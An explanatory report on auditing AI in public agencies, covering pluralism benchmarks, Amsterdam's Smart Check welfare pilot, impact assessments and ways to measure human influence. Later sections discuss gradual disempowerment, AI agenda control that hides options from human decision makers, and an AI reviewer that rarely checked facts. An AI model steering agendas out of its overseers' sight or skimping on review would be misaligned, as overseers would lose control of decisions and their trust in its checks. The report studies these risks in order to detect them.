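For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited a sample of 1,208 people that matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. The study, known as OvertonBench, used 60 contested questions. Each participant wrote a short opinion on each of three questions and voted on at least ten opinions by other participants. They also rated answers from eight models by how well each answer represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).

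The researchers grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as holding one viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if the group rated its answer at least 4 on average. The score is the share of viewpoints covered, averaged over the questions. Gun control, for instance, had six viewpoints. An answer that covered only two of them, held by 61% and 5% of participants, would score 2/6 = 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by how many people hold it, and the same answer would get 0.66.

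The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on the unweighted version. Taking the best answer for each viewpoint from any of the models would raise the score to only 0.69. On the weighted version, a model that covered only the most common viewpoint on every question would score 0.52, and seven of the eight models scored lower. So the models often failed to satisfy the largest group, rather than simply siding with it. The researchers suggest that a large group's ratings may vary more, which would make an average of 4 harder to reach. All eight models are at least a year and a half old, and current models may score differently.

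Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could replace participants by predicting how each would rate an answer. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results, but they got it by replacing one model's ratings at a time and keeping the human ratings for the other seven. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes first in the predicted ranking but seventh in the human one. An office could use such predictions to discard obviously poor drafts, but it should ask people before claiming that they feel represented.

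Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose a definition of neutrality that has become more useful since the US government began to require "ideologically neutral" AI from its contractors. It has two parts. First, find the answers that nobody can improve for one side without making them worse for the other. Economists call this set the Pareto frontier. Then choose the answer on it that the two sides approve of most equally:

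y* = the answer y on the frontier with the smallest |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

where s₁ and s₂ are the average approval of the two sides, from 0 to 1. The researchers call this point maximum equal approval. The first part is necessary because an answer that everybody hates is also perfectly balanced.

They chose 20 issues that turn on values, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers, and took ten questions about each from Reddit, some neutral and some angry. Five models answered in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a "balanced" one, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. In all, 7,434 people stated their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. These are the average approval scores:

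| Answer | More conservative side | More liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Liberals and conservatives rated Grok's usual answers about as evenly as the balanced ones, but both sides liked Grok's less, so its answers are not neutral by this definition. Liberals liked the other four models' usual answers more than conservatives did. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, and every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides.

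On average, each side's approval was only six points lower for the balanced answer than for one written to agree with it. The drop was larger on some topics. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' approval fell by 14% on moving police funding to social services. All the answers, especially the models' usual ones, also did worse when the question was angry or loaded. The housing office should therefore test its agent on real complaints as well as on politely worded questions.

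### Whether approval is a good standard

An agent trained to maximise approval could learn to give vague answers that say very little, because they offend nobody. Stray and colleagues point out that refusing to answer may show no political slant but would not maximise approval. This is plausible for flat refusals but less convincing for warm, empty answers. None of the eight types of answer in the study was deliberately vague, so the results don't show how much approval such an answer would get. An office could add one to its own test to find out.

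Approval may also reward false balance, where an answer presents two sides as equally reasonable when they are not. One participant who read a balanced answer about school vouchers objected, "There are not two sides of this coin". Such reactions were rare, with people strongly disliking 4% of the balanced answers, compared with 7% of the models' usual answers and 14% of the one-sided ones. But a low rate of strong dislike does not show the balance was deserved, because people may approve of a misleading answer that flatters their side.

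Stray and colleagues limit the problem by choosing disputes about values rather than facts. They also expect each side to mark down the other's misleading arguments, which would make answers more accurate, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested this. For now, the housing office should check facts before it measures approval. If a resident asks whether the last shelter increased burglaries on the street, the agent should give the police figures, even if one side dislikes them.

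A third objection is that equal treatment favours whoever is already powerful. If landlords have lawyers and tenants do not, giving each side a paragraph leaves that advantage in place. Stray and colleagues reply that equal treatment gives a small side as much weight as a large one, that favouring one side would drive the other to a different source of information, and that people often disagree about who has the power. The first reply holds as long as the weaker group is counted as one of the sides. People who sleep outdoors may not be counted as a side in a dispute between landlords and tenants, and then equal approval does nothing for them.

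Somebody therefore has to decide which sides count, and Stray and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from justified representation. If there is room for k positions, any position shared by at least n/k people in a population of n would qualify. This makes the choice less arbitrary but brings back the problem of groups too small to qualify.

An agent that seeks approval only from the person asking may leave out everyone else's views. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer viewpoints once a user had revealed a belief. The office can check for this by asking the agent the same question with and without a sentence such as "I think newcomers should wait longer", then counting the views in each answer.

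### When the senses conflict

Suppose 100 people comment on a plan for a new shelter, and the agent can include four statements in a briefing to the council. Of the 80 commenters who live nearby, 60 oppose the shelter and 20 support it. The other 20 commenters sleep outdoors. Twelve of them support the shelter, and eight say they would not use it because it bans dogs.

Proportional voice would give three statements to the 60 opponents and one to the 32 supporters. The eight dog owners would get none, because a group needs 25 people to earn a statement. Fair portrayal requires a statement about the dog ban, because without it the people who sleep outdoors would seem to agree with one another. Balanced approval would probably favour two statements for each side, as in the answers that did best in the study by Stray and colleagues. But councillors might then think that opinion was evenly divided,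 when opponents outnumber supporters by almost two to one. Equal accuracy requires reporting that 75% of the neighbours are against and 60% of those who sleep outdoors are in favour. Supporters who live nearby might like the briefing less if it opened with the neighbours' figure.

*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) gives an example of how ranking posts by shared approval can keep people from being heard. On a website for fans of two rival basketball teams, the only posts that appeal to both groups might be about a man who once played for both teams. Ranking by shared approval would fill the page with posts about him and push down nearly everything the fans came to discuss.

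The right choice depends on what the office will use the output for. If it wants to predict how groups will react to a rule, equal accuracy matters most, and the worst-group score should count for a lot if a mistake about one group could hurt its members. If it is filling a fixed number of places, such as those on an agenda or a list of questions for experts, it should use proportional voice. If the agent describes people who are not present, fair portrayal matters most. If the agent answers the public on a contested issue, balanced approval is a sensible goal once somebody has checked the facts.

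Wu and Bodhwani think a tool can defensibly report how common each view is or give neglected views more room, as long as evaluators say which one it does. The office should write down its choice before it sees any results, as with its questionnaire checks.

The agent can also set minimum standards for the senses it does not put first. For the shelter briefing, the council mainly needs to know what people think and why, so the agent could open with the percentages for each group and use the four statements to give people's reasons. Two could come from opponents, one from supporters and one from the people with dogs. The opponents would lose one of their three statements, but the opening percentages would still show that they are the majority. The council would also learn that allowing dogs might bring in eight people who would otherwise stay outside.

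## Assessing a whole automated institution

An agent can rank applicants just as residents would and still be part of a housing office that residents would reject, because the agent controls only part of what happens. Eligibility rules determine who gets onto the list, and the budget determines how many flats there are. Thresholds determine which files get a closer look, and the appeals procedure affects whether anyone corrects a mistake.

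Suppose 100 households sleep outdoors and residents want them housed first (all figures are invented). An old rule excludes 30 of them before the agent sees them, because they cannot prove two years' residence in the city. The agent puts the other 70 at the top of its ranking, but 14 miss their offer because the office phones only once, and 14 more lose the flat because they cannot pay the deposit within a week. Only 42 households move in, although the agent would get a perfect score on a test of its ranking.

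To find such losses, the office can follow a random sample of households from first contact to final outcome and record where any drop out. It can also estimate decision weights from which households moved in, as well as from the agent's rankings. Comparing the two sets of weights would show how much of the residents' priority remains after a case passes through the institution's levels. Edelman and colleagues warned that an institution can lose track of what people meant at these levels.

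### Congruence and responsiveness

Political scientists compare policy with public opinion in two main ways. Congruence is whether policy agrees with what people want now, and responsiveness is whether it moves when they change their minds. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, uses a standard equation for the relationship:

policy = α + β × preferences + e

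Here β measures responsiveness, α shows whether people get more or less of a policy than they want, and e is everything else. Under one strict definition, congruence is perfect when α is 0 and β is 1. Other researchers use the word more loosely, for example to mean that the government adopts a policy that a majority supports.

Suppose three surveys ask residents what share of flats should go to households in danger, and two offices set their shares as follows (again invented):

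| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents want | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Office A gives | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Office B gives | 20% | 40% | 60% |

Office A has a β of 0, because it never moves. Office B has a β of 1 and an α of −20 points, because it follows every change but always gives too little. After two surveys, Office A looks better, since it is 10 points from what residents want and Office B is 20 points away. By the third survey, Office A is 30 points away and Office B is still 20.

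An office that fits its agent to one survey and never updates it will behave like Office A. Any distance between a model's answers and people's answers at a single time measures only congruence. Measuring responsiveness requires at least two surveys and a real change in opinion between them.

### Whose wishes policy follows

Even when policy follows public opinion, it may follow the opinions of only some people. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014), the best-known study of this problem, uses 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002. For each one, Gilens had estimated support at different income levels and checked whether the change happened within four years. In a statistical model that included average citizens, the affluent and interest groups, the estimated influence of average citizens was 0.03, compared with 0.76 for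 the affluent.

Critics replied that the middle and the rich mostly want the same things. *When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of 1,779 proposals. The rich got their way on 53% of these and the middle on 47%. *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (Enns, 2015) argued that even where the groups' levels of support differ, policy ends up about where it would be if politicians represented the middle and ignored the rich. Gilens had pointed out that the rich were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. *Reconsidering the Middle* (Enns, 2015) replied that this result came from 5.1% of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed only about 20 outcomes.

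Gilens objected in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that getting your way because richer people happen to agree with you is not the same as having influence. This seems right, but it means the disagreement is partly about what to measure. The critics' figures mainly measure congruence, while Gilens was interested in responsiveness.

In 2026, Enns also challenged the evidence on responsiveness. To separate the rich from the poor, Gilens had looked at policies on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. This can hide the influence of the poor. In an invented example, suppose that among policies the rich like more than the poor do, the government adopts 40% of those that 20% of the poor support, and 50% of those that 40% of the poor support. Among policies the poor like more, it adopts 35% of those that 60% of the poor support, and 45% of those that 80%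 of the poor support. Within each set, 20 more points of support from the poor raise the chance of adoption by 10 points. But a straight line fitted to all four results is flat, so the poor seem to have no influence, which is an example of Simpson's paradox.

In the real data, Gilens's method gave an estimate of 0.02 for the poor and 0.46 for the affluent. When Enns allowed the two sets of policies to have different average chances of adoption, the estimates became 0.33 and 0.31. The higher estimate for the poor does not show that they influence policy, because the groups' views are so similar that a corrected method still gave the poor an estimate of 0.31 in simulations where only the affluent had any influence. Enns concludes that the data cannot show which income group policy follows, though they do show that policy is related to the views of the public as a whole.

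It is also hard to tell whose views an automated agency follows when the groups it serves mostly agree. If applicants and taxpayers agree on 90% of the housing office's rules, an office that listens only to taxpayers will still match applicants on that 90%. The office therefore has to examine the disputed rules separately and report how few there are. Unlike researchers who study Congress, it can rerun the same software with one group's views changed and the other's held fixed.

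The results also depend on which groups are compared. The "affluent" in Gilens's data are at the 90th income percentile, which in 2022 meant a family income of about $155,000, roughly the combined pay of two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. The data don't measure the influence of billionaires. A housing office that compared renters with owners could likewise miss the influence of three large landlords.

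### Why country scores miss automation

Published indices of democracy describe whole countries, so they do not solve this problem. *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026), from International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, covers 174 countries from 1975 to 2025 with 155 indicators. It divides representation into six parts: credible elections, inclusive suffrage, free political parties, elected government, an effective parliament and local democracy. These are sensible measures of whether people can choose and remove their rulers.

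But if a city replaced its caseworkers with an agent and elections carried on as before, all six scores could stay the same, even if the agent began refusing flats to people who write poor English. Even the local democracy score covers only whether local governments are freely elected and have real influence, not what happens inside their offices. A high national score is some reassurance that voters could punish the council for a bad system, provided they find out about it.

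### From a value to a threshold

Assessing an agency requires turning broad public values into things its staff can check. Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues describe this as a cycle in *Design heuristics for ethical online institutions*. The designers choose the values, then link each one to means that support it and ends that would show success. They represent these in the system, decide how to measure them, and settle what happens when values conflict. The owner, the engineers and the users usually want different things from the system. Noriega and colleagues give priority to the owner's values in the decision to launch and to the users' values in evaluation.

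Public reactions can help the office choose which values to measure. *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence* (Schiff, Schiff and Pierson, 2022) reports a survey experiment with 1,460 American adults that tested fairness, transparency and human responsiveness in automated decisions about child welfare and criminal justice. People judged the government much more harshly when the system was unfair or opaque, whatever their politics and even if it did not affect them personally. Schiff and colleagues do not single out failures of human responsiveness. The office should still measure it, because it matters mostly to people who need a wrong decision corrected, and a survey of the general public may give it little weight.

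For the housing office, the three values might become:

| Value | Goal | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Applicants get equally careful decisions in any language | Share of refusals that a second official would overturn, by language | At most 3 points between languages |
| Transparency | Refused applicants know why | Share who can give the main reason when an interviewer phones | At least 80% |
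| Human responsiveness | Applicants can reach someone able to change the decision | Share of appeals that such a person answers within ten working days | At least 90% |

Each step loses something. An applicant may understand the reason for a refusal but have no way to challenge it, and a prompt answer to an appeal may be careless. The office also needs enough data to apply its thresholds. If about 10% of refusals are wrong and the office rechecks 200 in each of two languages, the margin of error on the difference between the two error rates is about 6 points, so the office often couldn't tell whether the difference exceeds a 3-point limit. Reducing the margin to 3 points would require rechecking about 770 refusals in each language.

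In Amsterdam, for example, the city council asked for an indicator of whether people on welfare felt that officials treated them with respect. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, a draft reply from the city government, describes surveys in which people rate the statement "I felt treated with respect" from 1 to 5. The city considers an average of 4 or more sufficient, and most of its averages were above 4. But the average would also be 4 if a quarter of people gave the lowest score and everyone else gave the highest. The city also received 301 complaints about treatment in three years. It did not sort them by type, and only four since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in the recorded subject. This low count is weak evidence that discrimination was rare, especially because the city's own research had found discrimination and racism within the organisation.

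### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam also tried to build a fair algorithm for checking welfare applications. At the time, caseworkers screened each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people at home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications with serious errors. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

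Smart Check used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, to compute a risk score, and it flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The developers chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it could have learned the investigators' biases along with their knowledge. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* adds that the city admitted the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation.

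#### Four ways to count unfair flags

Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the model and had the city run tests on its data. The results for the first version show how much depends on the definition of fairness:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
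| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the second measure and on non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

No imperfect model can usually satisfy all of these measures at once. Let p be the share of a group who deserve investigation, t the share of those people whom the model catches, and d the share of its flags that are wrong. The share of people flagged among those with nothing to investigate is then

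f = t × p/(1 − p) × d/(1 − d)

The figures in the table imply that p was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. If the model caught half of the deserving cases in each group, and a third of its flags in each group were wrong, it would still flag 22% of blameless Dutch applicants and 38% of blameless non-Dutch ones. The values of p may also be biased, since they depend on how officials labelled people.

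The formula shows that the gaps cannot all disappear while p differs between groups and the model makes mistakes. It does not show that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another, as Lighthouse Reports concludes, because a more accurate model could narrow several gaps together.

When the city tested the first version in 2022, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Western ones to be wrongly flagged. The team also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found the opposite pattern, with women and Dutch nationals wrongly flagged more often. To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that deserved investigation, it gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western ones more, and it did the reverse for cases that didn't. This almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western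 applicants, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew, and so did the difference between groups in how often a flag was wrong.

#### What the residents' council said

The city consulted its data protection officer, a privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved. It also consulted the Participation Council, 15 people who included benefit recipients and their advocates. After three meetings, the members were still opposed. They persuaded the city to use fewer variables and drop age. In March 2022, they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. They argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so checking everyone by algorithm was disproportionate.

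Smart Check looked for serious mistakes as well as fraud, and caseworkers were already flagging about 7% of people, so the 3% figure is not quite the right comparison. The council's broader objection is harder to answer. Advocates wanted benefits that kept up with the cost of living, less paperwork and less suspicion from officials, and even a perfectly fair Smart Check would have done little about the first two. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

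Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed, because its members were too emotional about the welfare system and feared another scandal. The city went ahead, and elected members of the city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing them rather than asking them.

#### The pilot and its end

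The pilot took place in 2023, from April to July according to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. One likely reason is that the cut-off of 0.56 was too low, because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, a much higher share than among ordinary applicants.

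The bias also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. Some of this may be chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women (invented figures that give the same 22% difference), the margin of error on the 2.2-point gap would be about 3 points. A longer pilot might have shown whether the differences were real, and de Koning's team wanted another 12 months. But the city could not show that the model was fair, and it had no gain in accuracy to justify the risk. In November 2023, the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project, which had cost roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

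Amsterdam then went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions were biased according to the city's own tests. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the process, according to the Pulitzer Center. Ending the pilot was reasonable, but it did not help the people whom caseworkers wrongly flag.

Official descriptions of the project leave much of this out. The register entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists better judgement than staff as one of its advantages. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* includes the project and says the Participation Council gave "valuable input", but does not mention that the council asked the city to stop.

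In January 2024, the city abolished the Participation Council. The decision cites an evaluation that found the council was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check, so there is no good evidence that the abolition was connected to it. A successor council now reserves at least six of its up to twelve seats for recipients or their organisations (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet*, 2025). Former members of the old council cannot join (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025).

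Testing a system and stopping it early can prevent harm like that of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The national government used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021. By contrast, Amsterdam found the problem with its system after a few months and 1,600 applications.

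### Official assessments

Amsterdam had completed a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethics guide before the pilot, but none of them gave the people affected the power to stop the pilot. Assessments other authorities require or offer differ mainly in what they examine and whether they involve the people affected.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI. The requirement covers systems that decide who is eligible for public assistance, including help with housing. The body must describe how it will use the system, who could be affected, what harm could follow, how people will supervise it and how complaints will work. The Act's preamble says the body could involve representatives of affected groups, but the article does not require this. The duty was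 due to start in August 2026, but an amendment moved it to 2 December 2027 for such systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

In 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted an assessment method called HUDERIA. Assessors first examine the context to decide whether the system is risky enough to need a full assessment. They then consult affected people, judge how severe and likely the harm is, and plan how to reduce it. Of the four schemes compared here, HUDERIA gives affected people the largest role, but no agency has to use it.

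Canada's algorithmic impact assessment is a scored questionnaire that federal departments must complete and publish. The score places a system on one of four levels, and at the top two a human must make the final decision. Good answers about safeguards, which include consultation, can lower the score by 15%. That reduction would move a system with a raw score of 55% from level three to level two, where software may decide alone. Departments report whom they consulted, but they get credit even if those people objected. Under the same rules, Amsterdam could have claimed credit for its meetings with the Participation Council.

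The US rule is a condition for buying AI rather than an impact assessment. An executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and guidance that December explained how to put this into contracts. Neither requires agencies to ask the people affected by their decisions anything, and both apply to the model, not to the agency's rules. If a chatbot explained a harsh eligibility rule in neutral language, the agency would still comply. Stray and colleagues propose testing neutrality as balanced approval, which would at least involve asking people on both sides.

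| | Compulsory? | Examines | Asks affected people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rights assessment | Yes, from December 2027 | The system and how a public body uses it | Optional |
| HUDERIA | No | The system, its context and its effects | Recommended |
| Canadian questionnaire | Yes, for federal departments | The system, the decision and the safeguards | Asks whether the department consulted them |
| US neutrality rule | Yes, for federal purchases | The language model | No |

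A right of appeal is a poor substitute for consulting people beforehand. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that the prospect of being able to appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic opposition to it.

The housing office can improve any of these forms by adding three questions: whether the affected people's representatives want the project to go ahead, what the office changed because of them, and why it is proceeding if they said no. It should publish the representatives' answers next to its own and state who could stop the system even if everyone else wanted to continue. In Amsterdam, the alderman had that power but the Participation Council did not.

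## Testing whether people still shape the institution

The housing office could pass every test so far even if residents had lost the power to change it. Its agent might rank households as residents would, make few mistakes in any language, and leave staff enough time to answer appeals. But if residents wanted something different next year, perhaps the staff wouldn't know how to alter the ranking, and no one outside the office could make them try. The agent might also have changed what residents want, so that its ranking matched their values partly because it had influenced them.

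### Why automation could weaken people's influence

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and five colleagues used the term "gradual disempowerment" for a slow loss of human influence that requires no sudden takeover by AI. People influence institutions through formal controls such as voting, but also because institutions need them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a company needs workers and customers, so both have a reason to treat these people tolerably well even when no law requires it. If AI does more of the work, institutions have less reason to do so. Formal controls may weaken too, since people with less economic power usually have less political influence.

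The same thing could happen on a small scale in the housing office. If the city council ordered caseworkers to drop any applicant who missed one phone call, some would argue and some would quietly phone again. If they all refused, the office could not give out any flats. An agent in their place would apply the rule the same afternoon. But until the council gave such an order, the office's results could look as good as before or better, so testing the agent's rankings would not reveal the change.

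Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking human influence separately in the economy, culture and government. Their indicators include AI's share of GDP, counted apart from labour and capital, and measures of how much AI contributes to culture and to important decisions. They admit that this is difficult, partly because many of these systems have no outside reference point for judging how well they serve people. A survey of residents gives the housing office such a reference point, but only if the agent has little effect on the answers.

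Heavy use of AI is weak evidence that people have lost influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people who use AI to write all their code are not necessarily disempowered and may be getting more valuable work done. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who has authority. So the fact that the office's agent writes every refusal letter is little evidence that people there have lost influence.

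The office would learn more by testing whether councillors can predict what the agent will do, since people have less control over a system they cannot predict. Each year, it could show them 20 pairs of files and ask which household the agent put first in each pair. If they got 17 right in the first year and 11 in the third, they would be close to guessing, and could hardly be steering the agent on purpose.

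Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for treating people as onlookers. He argues that these scenarios include only feedback loops that make matters worse, and leave out the strikes, protests and laws that could slow or reverse the trend. His examples include the Luddites (English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811–12) and the American screenwriters who demanded limits on AI in 2023. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to follow different paths because their institutions differ.

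This is a good reason not to treat the decline as inevitable, and Amsterdam's decision to stop Smart Check is a small example of people reversing course. But strikes work because employers need the strikers, and automation might remove that need. Much therefore depends on whether people react while they still have leverage.

Some AI safety researchers are sceptical for another reason, which is that if every AI system reliably did what its user wanted, at little extra cost, people could use their own systems to defend their interests. But the housing agent's user is the office, so an agent that obeyed the office perfectly would give applicants no additional influence.

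### Counting who can settle a decision

A group of decision makers is a decisive coalition if it can settle an outcome no matter what everyone else does. It is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, use these coalitions to measure how much decision-making power people have lost to AI. Their three metrics are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

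Suppose a board of five sets the office's rules by majority vote. Any three members who agree can settle a vote, and there are ten ways to choose three members from five, so the board has ten minimal coalitions. Their composition changes as AI systems replace people on the board:

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
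| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, six of the mixed coalitions include one AI system and three include both. People still have a majority, but they can settle a vote on their own only if all three agree. With three AI members, people need at least one AI system's vote to settle anything, and the AI systems can settle any vote without people. A minimal coalition has three members in every row, so an auditor who tracked only coalition size would miss this change.

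The counts also don't measure how often each coalition forms. Suppose the board has two AI members that are copies of one model and always vote alike, while the three people vote independently and are each equally likely to vote yes or no. The AI members then lose only when all three people oppose them, which happens one time in eight. An auditor should therefore examine past votes as well as the board's rules.

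Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people can lose power. Human disenfranchisement removes people from a decision, AI enfranchisement gives AI systems a part in it, and agenda control lets AI systems determine which options reach the people who decide. Agenda control is particularly hard to detect. If an AI agent picked three of ten proposed rules for an all-human board to vote on, all ten minimal coalitions would still consist entirely of people. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control practically invisible, because people never hear of the options the AI left out. The board could check by reading a random sample of the discarded proposals and counting how many it would have preferred to the three it saw.

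The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides every choice. This does not by itself show that AI is in control, because an office whose human director decides everything would also fit. The office therefore also has to report who is in the coalition. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human membership in high-stakes areas. One possible rule is that every minimal coalition must include a person. The board would meet this rule with two AI members but break it with three.

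Boudreaux gives several reasons why people might not regain control from AI systems. The systems would have to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected decisions would be complex and expensive. The office could test its own skills directly by having caseworkers allocate a week's flats without the agent once a year, and recording how long they took and how many of their decisions a second official would overturn.

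### What override and appeal rates leave out

A seat on the board means little if the person in it approves whatever the software recommends. RAND and *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) both suggest tracking how often people override AI recommendations. A falling rate is a reason to investigate, but it has more than one explanation. If reviewers never reject a correct recommendation, then

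override rate = agent's error rate × share of errors that reviewers catch

The override rate is 2% whether the agent is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers catch every mistake, or it is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers catch a fifth of the mistakes.

People might need to override even an agent that predicted perfectly. Rambjer (2025) makes this argument in *Prediction versus Discretion* about software that assigns jobseekers to employment programmes based on their risk of unemployment. The people at highest risk are not always those a programme helps most, so caseworkers might do some good by departing from an accurate prediction.

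In Poland's job centres, software meant to advise clerks often made the decision in practice. From 2014, the centres used 24 facts about each unemployed person to assign one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could apply for. The design left the final decision to a clerk, but according to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), many clerks treated the computer's answer as final. Others used it as one part of a wider assessment, and some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected. If a clerk did this by changing the person's data before the computer scored it, a log of overrides would not record the change, even though the clerk had made the decision.

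Staff who followed the software did not necessarily approve of it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes a government evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted changes. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all affected how staff oversaw the system. Telling clerks to think more critically would not be enough if the rules made a profile hard to change, as they did in Poland.

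Appeal rates can also be misleading because they leave out mistakes that nobody appeals. In an invented example, the housing office refuses 1,000 households, of which 20 appeal and 12 win. A second official then rechecks 100 of the 980 refusals that nobody appealed and finds 10 mistakes. That suggests about 98 mistakes among the 980, so appeals corrected only 12 of about 110 mistakes.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

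The office can test whether reviewers would catch mistakes by planting some. It takes real files, replaces the agent's recommendation with one that is clearly wrong, and mixes these files into the normal work. Someone has to intercept the planted files afterwards so that no applicant is harmed.

*EduPanel* (2026) tested experts in this way as they checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases after seeing a planted error and in 17% after seeing a correct AI rating, so counting revisions would have been a poor way to measure whether they noticed mistakes.

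If housing reviewers performed like these experts and the agent was wrong in 5% of cases, they would object to about 12% of its recommendations. Fewer than a fifth of those objections would concern real mistakes, and the reviewers would miss more than half of the agent's mistakes, even though the objection rate might suggest vigorous oversight.

The office needs enough planted errors to measure the catch rate. If reviewers catch 44% of them, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 50 planted errors and about 7 with 200. But planting many errors makes mistakes more common than usual, which may make reviewers more careful.

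*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives some evidence for this, though from an AI reviewer rather than people. The AI reviewed drafts of financial figures, each with one wrong number or none. When the error rate was 2%, three in four reviews checked nothing. In one part of the study, all 20 reviews that looked up a line exposing the wrong figure went on to correct it, so the reviewer's main weakness was not looking. An office that uses a second model to check its agent should therefore record how many facts the checker looks up. It should also plant errors at a realistic rate, although at 2% it would need 10,000 files to plant 200 errors.

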